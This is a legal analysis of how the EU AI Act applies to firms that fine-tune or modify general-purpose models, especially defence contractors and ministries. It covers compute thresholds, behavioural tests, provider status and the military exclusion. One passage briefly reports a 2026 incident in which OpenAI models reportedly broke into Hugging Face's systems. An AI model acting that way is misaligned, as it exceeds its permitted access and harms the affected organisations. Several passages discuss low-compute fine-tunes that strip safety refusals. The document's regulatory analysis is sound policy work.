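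The deleted rule on combined totals matters for a contractor whose fine-tune stays under the one-third limit but brings the total above 10^25. The Commission explained in the draft that, without the rule, nobody would have assessed the resulting model, because the original was not yet in the class that requires an assessment. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (published online in December 2025), approve of the rule because it stops companies from avoiding the duties by splitting development among several firms. (They describe the draft's one-third limit as relative to the original model, but it became so only in the final text.) The deletion weakens the argument that such a contractor becomes a provider, since the Commission had written exactly that rule and then removed it. It doesn't defeat the argument, because the Guidelines give no reason for the deletion, the problem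 the rule addressed remains, and Article 51(2) still presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25.

The final text also omits the AI Office's April 2025 assumption that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly. It contains only the remark that few modifications may meet the compute criterion. The omission could be simple editing, but the Commission is no longer on record as believing that no such modifications exist yet.

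Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two texts, concludes that original providers will need to consider what their licences should require of modifiers, such as information about how the modified model performs.

### Small modifications with large effects

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how a modifier can make a model riskier by adding capability or by weakening the original developer's safeguards.

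Davidson and colleagues studied techniques that improve a model after its main training, and expressed each gain as the amount of extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and many were worth more than a twentyfold one, while fine-tuning typically used under 1% of the original training compute. These gains were measured on particular benchmarks, and not every technique involves training. Still, a modifier that uses 1% of the original compute may get an improvement on its chosen task that would otherwise have taken five times the compute, while staying far below the one-third threshold.

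Williams and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning with little compute can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes without the modifier intending it. Any compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary fine-tuning would also exempt these modifications.

There is less evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm and because journalists seldom ask whether anyone altered the underlying model. Their argument rests mainly on what researchers have shown to be possible.

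Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, take a more favourable view of compute. They accept that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's general capabilities, and they look for the point at which it becomes retraining in disguise. They start from published data on how a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. The error varies by about 1% at random, so they require a fall of 2% before they treat an improvement as real. On their formula this takes 14.4% more compute:

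0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

They round this up to 15% and propose that the United States count fine-tuning above that level towards the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, since revoked. By the same formula, a third more compute lowers the error by about 4%, twice the smallest improvement they consider reliable. By that standard, the Commission's threshold is a cautious but not absurd sign of broad improvement.

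The calculation assumes additional general training, but a defence contractor is more likely to train on a narrow selection of data. Pistillo and Villalobos show test scores for three families of models fine-tuned with less than a tenth of the original compute, and conclude that fine-tuning can significantly affect performance on narrow tasks. In a footnote, they mention a method that can drastically improve performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

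The other loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos describe also make a compute ratio understate how much a model has changed. They estimate that distillation can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and they recommend that regulators allow for this. Their proposal covers the thresholds for whole models, but if the Commission extended it to modifiers, a contractor that distilled a stronger model's skills with 4% of the original compute could count as having used 40%. Enlarging an existing model takes 20% to 76% less compute than training a new one. A contractor can also leave the weights unchanged and let the model work longer on each question. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each use can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute.

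### The case against regulating modifiers directly

Williams and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a much lower threshold, even though they consider the risk real, because modifiers are numerous and varied. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, reportedly hosted over 900,000 when they wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modification, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 client organisations during 2023. Rules for all modifiers would burden small firms most and could drive some out of the market. Others might ignore the rules, expecting nobody to check. Many modifiers also know too little about the original model, or have too little access to it, to find the risks they have created.

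Williams and colleagues compare direct regulation with two alternatives. Governments could require the original developers to manage the risks of modification, for example by restricting what customers may change, or they could clarify liability law and publish voluntary guidance. Duties on original developers would apply to far fewer companies, but many would be impractical once a developer has released the weights, and regulators might have no direct power over a firm that made a harmful modification. Liability applies only after someone has been harmed and can prove the cause.

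They recommend voluntary guidance, duties on original developers, and close monitoring to see whether modifiers need rules too. Under the rules they sketch, a modifier would be covered only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either had knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards or had other reason to believe that the risk might now be unacceptable. That reason could be a warning from the original developer, a marked gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. The modifier would then have to register and show either that it had not raised the risk too far or that it had contained it, for instance by confining the model to a restricted environment.

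Compute is only one of several warning signs in this scheme, which seems a better use of it. The drawback is that modifiers must judge their own work, and those with more to hide have a stronger incentive to do so dishonestly. Williams and colleagues accept this because they doubt that any fixed list could cover the range of possible modifications.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

A regulator could instead test the model before and after. The Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, commissioned a study of how this might work. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose testing both versions on a few broad abilities and adding up the differences:

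d = Σ |C_original,i − C_modified,i|

Here C_i is a model's level on ability i. If the original scores 3, 4, 2 and 3 on four abilities and the modified version scores 3, 5, 2 and 3.5, the distance is 1.5. If the distance exceeded some cutoff, the modified version would count as a new model. As long as successive changes push each ability in the same direction, three small changes add up to the same distance as one large one, so modifiers gain nothing by dividing the work among three firms.

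Another method compares the two versions question by question, using a score called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the level of agreement two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach by chance. A score of 1 means both versions always make the same choice with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. This method detects narrow changes, and a regulator can apply it to a field of concern by choosing questions from that field.

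Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare models' broad abilities, because breadth defines a general-purpose model. They acknowledge that this test would not treat a model as new if it had only improved at a few specific tasks. They also note that a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, can change along with its risk while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest measuring propensities too, but leave this to future work. Their preferred test could therefore classify a model that has lost its safeguards as unchanged.

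Testing every modified model would be a burden, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies: compute, cost, the amount and variety of data, and how much the weights changed. But how a proxy relates to behaviour depends on the method of modification, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. They propose an experiment in which researchers would take one common method, vary its settings across several models, and measure how much the models' abilities change. The researchers would derive a limit from a proxy only if it predicted that change.

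The Commission's outside experts set no thresholds, because where to draw the line is partly a legal and political choice and they had no data on how many modified models each possible cutoff would classify as new. According to the European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025), the work behind this series of studies informed the Guidelines. The Commission chose a proxy and a number while these experts were still calling for the experiments that would test them. The threshold of "a third" remains an educated guess, though the Commission had little alternative, since the duties were due to start in August 2025 and companies wanted to know whether they were covered.

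The study also weakens the Commission's argument about foresight. The Commission treats modifications above one third as unforeseeable by the original provider, which suggests that the provider can foresee smaller ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can reliably predict the most that a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon.

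Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold but also require modifiers to carry out "consequence scanning", a short structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if the review revealed major risks, however little compute it had used. They would usually exempt fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data. Fine-tuning a model for internal use by a law enforcement agency could make the modifier a provider even if the fine-tuning was modest, because the new data might affect due process or fundamental rights. Article 55 would apply only if the systemic risk changed; other serious risks would lead to the lighter duties.

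This proposal fits the Act's purpose better than compute alone does, but its legal basis is less secure. Hacker and Holweg build it by analogy with the rules on substantial modification of high-risk AI systems, which depend partly on a system's intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that a general-purpose model has no intended purpose, so the concept doesn't apply directly.

### Defence fine-tunes under the different tests

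A typical defence fine-tune, such as EdgeRunner 20B, uses a small, specialised dataset. It greatly changes how the model is used but has very little effect on its general capability.

The table applies the tests to four invented modifications of a model with systemic risk. The results are inferences, since none of the sources discusses these cases.

| Modification and share of original compute | Above one third? | Broad abilities (Pacchiardi and colleagues) | Sketch by Williams and colleagues | Test by Hacker and Holweg |
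|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds manuals and doctrine (0.1%) | No | Little change | Probably out of scope | Depends on the review |
| Removes refusals on weapons questions (0.01%) | No | Little or no change | In scope | Probably a provider |
| Trains the model for cyber operations (20%) | No | Perhaps a moderate change | Probably in scope | Probably a provider |
| Continues pre-training on a very large mixed corpus (50%) | Yes | Probably a large change | Depends on the risk | Provider |

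The tests' results differ most when a fine-tune removes refusals. A military customer may have good reason to remove them, because a model that declines to discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal team. The same change would make the model more dangerous if it leaked. Only the tests based on safeguards or consequences detect this change, while those based on compute or broad abilities do not.

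A change of use alone, such as a contractor switching a model from drafting letters to drafting strike plans, does not meet the Commission's criterion. The Commission listed generality, capabilities and systemic risk but left out purpose, which the *Blue Guide* includes. The rules for AI systems are different. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a system designed for a low-risk use that moves into a higher tier when someone repurposes it for a high-risk area.

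A fine-tune may make a model much more dangerous without changing its *systemic* risk, because a systemic risk must affect the Union market significantly and be able to spread at scale. A targeting model on an isolated military network could get people killed without meeting either condition, whereas a model trained to find and exploit software flaws could meet both if it escaped. A fine-tune could also count as a significant change in "capabilities", but the Commission has not explained how broad the gain must be. Better answers about infantry tactics probably would not qualify. A marked gain in offensive cyber operations might, because the original provider would have to treat the same ability as a possible systemic risk.

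A contractor in that position should not rely on the ratio alone. It can run the same tests on the original and modified models, including tests of which requests each one refuses, and keep the results. If the AI Office later asks whether the change was significant, that comparison will be much better evidence than a FLOP count.

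## Who made the modification, and whether the result is on the Union market

A fine-tune can exceed the one-third threshold without creating new duties for anyone. The threshold applies only if someone other than the original provider did the training. Even then, Chapter V applies only if the result is still a general-purpose model and somebody has placed it on the Union market. It is usually obvious whether a commercial chatbot meets these conditions, but less so for a model that a ministry trains or runs on its own closed network.

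### Changes to the model and changes around it

Much of what a contractor does to adapt a model for military customers involves no training and leaves the weights unchanged. The contractor can write instructions that accompany every request, connect the model to a searchable library of doctrine, or remove a filter that blocks certain answers. These changes may still make the product behave very differently.

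The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", which makes it harder to say what counts as changing a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface. On this definition, fine-tuning changes the model even if it only adds a small set of new weights, while instructions, document libraries and filters belong to the system.

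Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese court case that depended on this distinction. The court held the developers of the chat application AlienChat responsible for its obscene output, rather than the underlying model, because components of the application had elicited the material. The proposed definition is not binding in the EU, but it is consistent with recital 97's distinction between models and systems. It also fits the compute test, since a contractor that does no training uses no training compute. Such a contractor is probably not a downstream modifier, though it may have duties as the provider of a system.

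### Extra training by the original provider

The European Commission counts everything the original provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same lifecycle, whether before or after release. It chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation and merging weights make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Under the April 2025 draft, a provider that used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify its own model would have created a distinct model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

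The final text has no such limit. A developer could use three times the original compute to make a military edition and it would still count as the same model, while a contractor that did the same would become the provider of a new one.

Anthropic's Claude Gov models, announced in 2025 for US national security agencies, are an example of a government edition made by the model's original developer. If a developer supplied such an edition in the Union, its existing duties would extend to the new training, so it would have to update the technical documentation and apply its copyright policy to the new data. For a model with systemic risk, the continuous risk assessment may include more thorough work before key decisions, and giving an army a version that refuses fewer requests looks like one. The developer must also keep counting compute and notify the Commission if the military training takes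 the model's total past 10^25 FLOP.

If the ordinary edition is already on sale in the Union, the developer can't easily argue that it never placed the military edition on the market. Placing on the market means the *first* making available, which happened with the ordinary edition. The military edition is a later stage of the same model, even if only one customer receives it. The Commission does not spell this out, but it follows from the same-lifecycle rule.

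The rule also covers work that another firm does on the provider's behalf. If a developer hires a specialist company to do the military training and then sells the result itself, the specialist is not a downstream modifier. By contrast, a licensee that fine-tunes a model for its own customers acts for itself, even if the licence sets conditions, because the licence permits the fine-tuning but does not instruct the licensee to do it. Joint projects, in which engineers from both companies work together, are harder to classify. The contract will matter, especially its terms on who decides what the training is for and who may supply the result.

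### Control of the weights

In a footnote to Section 3.2, the European Commission says that control of the model's weights may be important in deciding who made a modification.

The modifier is easy to identify when a contractor has downloaded the weights. EdgeRunner AI trained its military model from weights that OpenAI had released, so it could change them without involving OpenAI. The same is true of a ministry that downloads weights and trains them on its own classified files. Article 3(3) includes public authorities in its definition of a provider, so the ministry is not excluded just because it is part of a government.

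When a ministry hires a contractor to fine-tune a downloaded model, either could be the modifier. In one of the Commission's examples, the provider is the company that has a model developed on its behalf and then places it on the market, not the firm that developed it. A ministry that orders a fine-tune only for its own staff doesn't fit this example, because it doesn't place the model on any market. The contractor, which delivers the model for money, looks more like the provider. The example would fit much better if the ministry distributed the model to industry under its own name.

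In the footnote, the Commission had hosted fine-tuning in mind. The customer uploads training examples, the training runs on the developer's servers, and the customer then uses the result through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another) without ever holding the weights. The Commission doesn't say who the modifier is in this arrangement, but if control matters, the developer is the stronger candidate. The fine-tune would then be part of the original model's lifecycle, and the one-third threshold would be irrelevant.

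On balance, it seems right to treat an ordinary hosted fine-tune as the developer's work, because only the developer can test the tuned weights directly or withdraw them. One objection is that the customer chose the data and the purpose, and is plainly not acting on the developer's behalf. Another is that a developer with thousands of customers would have to treat every private version as its own work, but it could assess the service as a whole, with limits on what customers may train, without opening a file for each customer.

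A ministry is unlikely to send secret material to an ordinary commercial API, and more likely to want the service inside its own data centre, where the developer's staff cannot see what happens. Control is then a matter of degree. If the ministry can freely copy, retrain and delete the weights, it is for practical purposes the modifier. If the weights are in sealed hardware that only the developer can open, the developer arguably still controls them, although it may know nothing about the training data. The parties can therefore influence who counts as the modifier by deciding who keeps the weights, and would benefit from settling this in the contract.

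### Whether the result is still general-purpose

A contractor that modifies a model takes on duties under Chapter V only if the result is a general-purpose model. Section 2.1 of the European Commission's Guidelines gives examples of models that are not general-purpose, most of them trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the lower marker of 10^23. A model that only plays chess or only simulates the weather is not general-purpose because it generates neither language nor images or video from text, and its narrow range of skills supports the same conclusion. A model that only transcribes speech does generate text, so it is excluded only because its range of skills is narrow.

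EdgeRunner 20B, a military chat assistant, performed about as well as its parent model on general benchmarks, so it remained general-purpose despite its specialised training and customers. Like the weather model, a network trained from scratch to recognise ships in radar data is not general-purpose, because it can only output labels.

A contractor might, however, fine-tune a chat model to read sensor reports and answer with one of forty categories. The test is what the model can do competently, not how the customer uses it. If the model can still summarise, translate and write code, it is general-purpose even when the screen shows only a category, because the screen is part of the system, not the model. If the training has destroyed those skills, or the contractor has replaced the final layer so that the model can output only category scores, it is probably no longer general-purpose.

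The Commission's examples of narrow models were all trained for a single task from the start, so they don't show how much generality a fine-tuned model must lose before it stops being general-purpose. Good results on a military task don't show whether the model has lost that generality. A contractor that wants to argue that it has should test the model on a broad set of ordinary tasks and keep the poor results as evidence.

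A significant change in generality is one of the things that make a modifier a provider, but a contractor that removes nearly all of a model's generality is not the provider of a general-purpose model, because the model is no longer general-purpose. This result is slightly odd but defensible, because Chapter V exists to deal with models that can do many things. A narrow model can still be lethal, but that is a matter for the rules on systems, if they apply to it.

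### Supply in the course of a commercial activity

Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, placing a model on the market means first making it available on the Union market. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Neither definition requires a public release.

The Act does not define commercial activity. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, cites the *Blue Guide*, where the Commission describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. A non-profit organisation can meet this description, depending on the circumstances, including how regularly it supplies products, the characteristics of those products and its intentions.

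A defence company that sells a fine-tuned model to a ministry in the Union clearly meets the definition. The European Commission lists copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as one way of placing it on the market, along with cloud services, downloads and physical copies. This applies even if the ministry is the only customer or its network is not connected to the internet.

A company may place its model on the Union market earlier than it expects. Defence work often passes through several firms, and if a small company supplies its model to a prime contractor in the Union, that delivery already counts as the first making available. The small company is then the provider of the model if its modification was large enough, and the prime contractor may be the provider of the finished system.

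A company can also place a model on the market by selling a system that contains it. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, gives the example of a company that builds another developer's model into a chatbot. Offering the chatbot in the Union also places the model on the market, but if the company has fine-tuned the model only modestly, it is the provider of the system alone, and the original developer keeps the duties for the model.

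### In-house use by armed forces

A ministry that trains a model for its own staff doesn't supply it to anyone outside and isn't engaged in commercial activity. Under the plain wording of Article 3(10), it has not placed the model on the market.

The last example in the European Commission's list casts some doubt on this. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market even if an organisation uses it only for internal work, provided that the work is essential to something the organisation supplies to third parties or affects people's rights in the Union. Scheduling vehicle maintenance would not meet this description, but vetting recruits or analysing the communications of people in the Union probably would. Defence itself is hard to describe as a service to third parties, though an air force that also handled civilian air traffic would be providing one.

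The Commission based its example on recital 97 but reversed it. Under the recital, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, the duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing products or services to others and do not affect people's rights. An exemption for one situation does not mean that the duties apply in every other, and the Commission itself wants readers to interpret its examples in line with Articles 3(9) and 3(10). An army that uses a model in ways that affect people's rights loses the exemption, but there must still be a supply in the course of a commercial activity, which is difficult to find.

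The Commission's example also covers only the rights of people in the Union, while the recital has no such limit. A model used to plan strikes abroad could therefore fall outside the example and still not qualify for the exemption.

A contractor's internal use of a model is easier to bring within the Act than an army's. A missile manufacturer that writes guidance software with its own fine-tuned model is using it in a process essential to a product it sells, and is certainly engaged in a commercial activity. A ministry that buys the missiles and uses a similar model for its own planning is not engaged in a commercial activity.

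The exemption for internal processes seems unavailable for models with systemic risk, because recital 97 adds that these "should always be subject" to the relevant duties. The word "always" probably removes only this exemption and does not extend the duties to models that nobody has placed on the market, because the same recital says that model providers' duties start when the model is placed on the market.

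### Models that are never released

Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article in Lawfare, a site on national security law, that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house. The article responds to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

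Pistillo reviews the arguments on both sides and considers the question open. One argument for coverage relies on a broad reading of "commercial activity". A 2023 EU regulation on products linked to deforestation has a similar phrase that covers use in a trader's own business. If the AI Act's phrase has the same meaning, a company that makes a model available to its own staff in the Union has placed it on the market.

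The wording of Article 2(1)(a) counts against this wide reading. The Act covers providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and "putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. If placing on the market included the provider's own use, the two terms would mean nearly the same thing. Pistillo acknowledges this difficulty and doubts that the wide reading reflects the natural meaning of the words.

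Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive. A model needs an interface, data and permissions to do much, so a company that uses one internally will nearly always build it into a system. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. In-house use would therefore bring the model within the Act through the system, and "putting into service" does not require commercial activity.

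If this is right, it weakens the position of armed forces as well as companies. A ministry that heavily retrained a model and built it into its own headquarters software could count as having placed the model on the market, even if it supplied the model to no one. However, the argument depends on a recital, which can help explain an article but cannot override it. Pistillo relies on that principle when discussing a different recital, and it seems to apply here too. Article 3(10) requires a commercial activity, so recital 97 should not be able to remove that requirement.

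Pistillo also points out that if internal models were left out, the Act would apply to an internal system built around a weak, specialised model but not to one built around the company's most capable general-purpose model. That would be a strange result for a law concerned with risk. It is a reason to read an unclear provision broadly, but it carries less weight against a condition that the legislature wrote into the definition. Coverage is quite plausible for a company with a business purpose, but it is the weaker reading for a ministry's purely internal model.

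Research is a partial exception. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release or first use. Pistillo uses two factors from EU chemicals law, the scale of the work and its purpose, to separate scientific from product-oriented research. On this approach, a small model that a defence laboratory trains to study how deception arises would probably qualify under Article 2(6). A prototype planning assistant would not, because it is being developed as a product. Article 2(8) would cover it during development, but that exclusion could end once staff began using it in real operations.

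### Free sharing between allies

If one member state's defence ministry gives a model to another's without charge, the model may still be on the Union market, because the definition expressly includes free supply. That again depends on whether the supply is commercial. A single transfer between two armies under a defence agreement doesn't look commercial, but regular deliveries to several countries, with paid support or an expectation of later orders, look rather more so. For cases in between, the *Blue Guide* factors that Pistillo cites leave much to judgement.

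The question may not need answering if a contractor has already sold the model to the first ministry, because that sale placed it on the Union market and the later gift is not a first making available. If the ministry trained the model itself, the gift could be the first supply.

Allies may also jointly fund a model. The European Commission says that when a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. A group of ministries should therefore decide early which of them is the coordinator, particularly if it plans to let companies use the model later.

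### Sale outside the Union and exclusion of the Union market

Selling a fine-tuned model only to an army outside the Union does not place it on the Union market, even if the seller is a company in Munich, because the rules for model providers depend on where the model goes. If the army's troops use the model at a base in Germany, they are using it in the Union, but it is less clear that they are using it "on the Union market". Pistillo notes that the meaning of that phrase is still unsettled. The company's own use of the model in Munich may also count as placing it on the Union market, if that use is essential to a service the company sells.

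Models can also reach the Union indirectly. An American developer might supply a model to a contractor outside the Union, which builds it into a system and sells that system to a logistics company in Spain. Once the system is on the Union market or in service there, the European Commission considers the model to be on the Union market too. The American developer is the model's provider, even if it has never dealt with a European customer.

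The developer can avoid this by excluding, in a "clear and unequivocal way", the model's distribution and use on the Union market. The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems intended for the Union. A contractor that nevertheless supplies such a system there becomes the provider of the model.

This could burden the contractor far more than the rule on modifiers would, because the amount of compute is irrelevant. A firm that fine-tuned the model with 0.1% of the original compute, or did not fine-tune it at all, could become the provider of the whole model. Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to its own modification, but that limit doesn't obviously apply to a contractor that is the provider because it brought the model into the Union. The contractor might have to document a pre-training run it played no part in and summarise data it has never seen, and a developer that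 chose to stay out of the Union has little reason to help.

The Commission doesn't prescribe a form for the exclusion. A licence term that names the Union and rules out both direct use and integration there would presumably be enough. A ban on military use would not be enough, because it restricts the purpose and leaves the Union market open. A developer that already offered the same model to customers in the Union through an API also couldn't rely on an exclusion in its licence for the weights, because it would have placed the model on the market itself.

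The Commission's wording also covers someone who puts a system into service in the Union without selling it. Read literally, that wording would make a ministry the provider of any excluded model it built into its own software. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(10), because the ministry is not engaged in commercial activity. If the system is exclusively military, the result also depends on the scope of Article 2(3).

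## Whether the military exclusion covers models as well as systems

A contractor that retrains a model heavily and sells the result to a ministry in the Union has duties under Chapter V unless the military exclusion in Article 2(3) takes the model out of the AI Act. The best-known sentence of Article 2(3) excludes AI *systems* used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and a general-purpose model is not a system. Press accounts often treat the model's exclusion as settled. For example, Constantin (2026) writes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the Act does not cover military or national security uses "at all", which is broader than the actual provision.

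### The three parts of Article 2(3)

The first part, which mentions neither systems nor models, excludes areas outside the scope of Union law from the Act. It also preserves the Member States' competences concerning national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work, so it can protect a private firm that gathers intelligence for a government.

The second part is what people usually mean by the military exclusion. It removes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It applies whether or not anyone has modified the system, and whether the body concerned is public or private. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the exclusion therefore depends on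 a system's purpose, not on who runs it.

The third part covers systems that are not placed on the market or put into service in the Union, but whose output is used there exclusively for the same purposes. Suppose an American company analyses satellite images in Virginia and sends its reports to a ministry in Warsaw. Without the third part, the Act would apply to the company under Article 2(1)(c) because its system's output is used in the Union. The Act has no equivalent rule for models. It covers them only when a provider places them on the Union market, so the drafters had no reason to mention them here.

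The 2026 amendments did not change any of the three parts. They replaced paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and added a paragraph 13, all on other subjects. The legislature did not add models to the exclusion, but that is weak evidence of whether it meant the exclusion to cover them, because its aim was to simplify the Act rather than to reconsider its scope.

### The argument from the wording

The military exclusion in the second part of Article 2(3) refers only to AI systems, whereas the research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) refer to "AI systems or AI models". Lawyers usually assume that such a difference in wording is deliberate, particularly within a single article. On this reading, a contractor that places a general-purpose model on the market has the usual duties, and the exclusion applies only to those who supply or use the system built around it.

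The open-source rule in Article 2(12) also supports reading "AI systems" in Article 2 as excluding models. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, apart from high-risk systems and a few others. Chapter V has a narrower exemption for open-source models, which is not available for models with systemic risk. If "AI systems" in Article 2 included models, a developer that released the weights of a very powerful model could rely on Article 2(12) and ignore Chapter V, and the narrower exemption would have almost no purpose. The phrase presumably has the same meaning in the military exclusion in Article 2(3).

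Under recital 97, the rules for models continue to apply once a model is part of a system. *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a guide by the law firm Steptoe, makes the same point. The European Commission likewise applies both the model rules and the system rules to AI agents, which are systems that usually contain a general-purpose model. If the two sets of rules apply in parallel, excluding a system from the system rules leaves the model inside it subject to the model rules. However, recital 97 does not mention excluded systems, so it supports the argument from Article 2 but does not settle the question by itself.

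The drafting history supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by a civil-society organisation, quotes a 2021 draft from the Council, where the member governments negotiate. In that draft, the military and research exclusions both named only AI systems. In the later draft in Algolia's *Article 2*, the research exclusion covered "AI systems and models". The negotiators had therefore added models to the research exclusion, but they never added them to the military one.

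Legislators may have forgotten to include models in the exclusion. The 2021 proposal regulated only systems, so "AI systems" then meant everything the law would cover, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, still describes the Act as applying in general to systems, not models. The drafting is also careless in places. Article 2(6) refers to models "put into service", although Article 3(11) defines that term only for systems. However, Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) dates the military exclusion to the final stage of negotiations, when the rules for general-purpose models were also under discussion. That makes an oversight less likely, but still possible.

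### The case for including models

A contractor might fine-tune a model solely to run inside a targeting system and deliver it only to the ministry that ordered the system. The model then serves only the excluded purpose, and it seems odd to exempt the system while regulating its most important component. Complying with the duties for models would also expose a good deal about the system. The technical documentation describes the training data, which may be secret, and if the model has systemic risk, the contractor must test it for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents to a civilian office in Brussels.

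The Act provides no way to decide what a model is for. Article 3(12) defines "intended purpose" only for AI systems. Chapter V applies to a model because of what it can do, regardless of what its first customer wants it for. The ministry could put the targeting system's model into a quite different product a week later.

Another argument for excluding military models is that the reasons for the exclusion apply to a model trained for war as much as to the system around it. Recital 24, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, relies on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of the Member States. For military and defence purposes, it also cites the special character of national and common defence policy, and describes public international law as the more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. The Treaty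 also ranks above the Act, so if Article 4(2) itself protects military models, it doesn't matter that the exclusion doesn't mention them. But the recital only explains why the legislature chose to exclude military systems. It does not show that the Treaty required that exclusion, let alone a wider one.

The best argument that the exclusion covers models is that the first part of Article 2(3) isn't limited to systems. A model can fall within it if supplying models to armed forces is an area outside Union law, or if regulating the supplier would affect a state's competence for national security. The first part doesn't mention defence, but this is probably a small obstacle, because the Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the state's essential functions and shielding society from serious threats, which must include defending the state's territory. That definition easily covers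 an army's air defences, but not its payroll software.

### Separating the supplier from the armed forces

A middle reading leaves the duties on a company that sells a model but not on the armed forces that train or use one. The company keeps its duties because the second part of Article 2(3) does not mention models. The ministry is free of them because the first part preserves its competence for national security. (It has usually not placed its own model on the market either, so it may not need the exclusion.)

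The first part also protects entities that a state entrusts with national security tasks, so it can cover private firms as well as public bodies. If a firm's engineers fine-tune a model inside a ministry's data centre, on the ministry's orders and for its use alone, the firm looks like an entrusted entity. A firm that develops a military assistant at its own expense and offers it to six governments looks like an ordinary seller. Many defence contracts fall between the two, and neither the Act nor the recitals explain how to classify them.

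The duties also differ in how much they interfere with a state's competence. Requiring a seller to have a copyright policy does not affect military operations. A public summary of training content is more sensitive if the content includes intelligence reports, and a Commission order to recall a model that an army relies on in the field would clearly affect national security. Someone who adopts the middle reading should probably accept that the first part can block particular measures even against a seller. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union helps here, since it allows a Member State to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. That right belongs to the state, so the contractor would need the ministry to object on its behalf.

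### What the Court of Justice cases add

Four judgments bear on these readings, although none of them concerns AI.

*Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (C-623/17) concerned a United Kingdom requirement that communications companies give the country's security agencies bulk data about their customers' communications. The British tribunal asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether, given Article 4(2), such a requirement fell "within the scope of Union law" (eucrim, *Case C-623/17*). The Court decided in 2020 that it did. *When is mass surveillance justified* (Woods, 2020) explains that the directive on electronic privacy excluded activities of the state "unrelated to fields in which individuals are active", but regulated the companies' own activities.

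In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (C-511/18), the Court of Justice of the EU considered French and Belgian laws that required companies to retain communications data. It held that a state cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by acting to protect national security. Vogiatzoglou reads the judgment as limiting the national security exception to purely governmental practices that involve no private actor.

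For AI systems, these judgments change little, because the second part of Article 2(3) expressly applies "regardless of the type of entity". Vogiatzoglou argues that this wording contravenes the Court's case law, which overrides the Act. That seems to go too far, because the Court prevented states from using national security to escape EU rules that already applied to companies, but did not require the legislature to regulate every company that supplies an army.

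The two cases matter much more for models than for systems, because a contractor supplying a model cannot point to an express exclusion. It has to rely on the first part of Article 2(3) and on Article 4(2) of the Treaty, and Article 4(2) did not exempt the British, French or Belgian measures from EU law. The contractor's position is arguably weaker than that of the communications companies in those cases, since it sells a product by choice and they acted under state orders. However, the Court was protecting the privacy of entire populations, and it might defer more to a government that wanted to keep the workings of a weapon secret.

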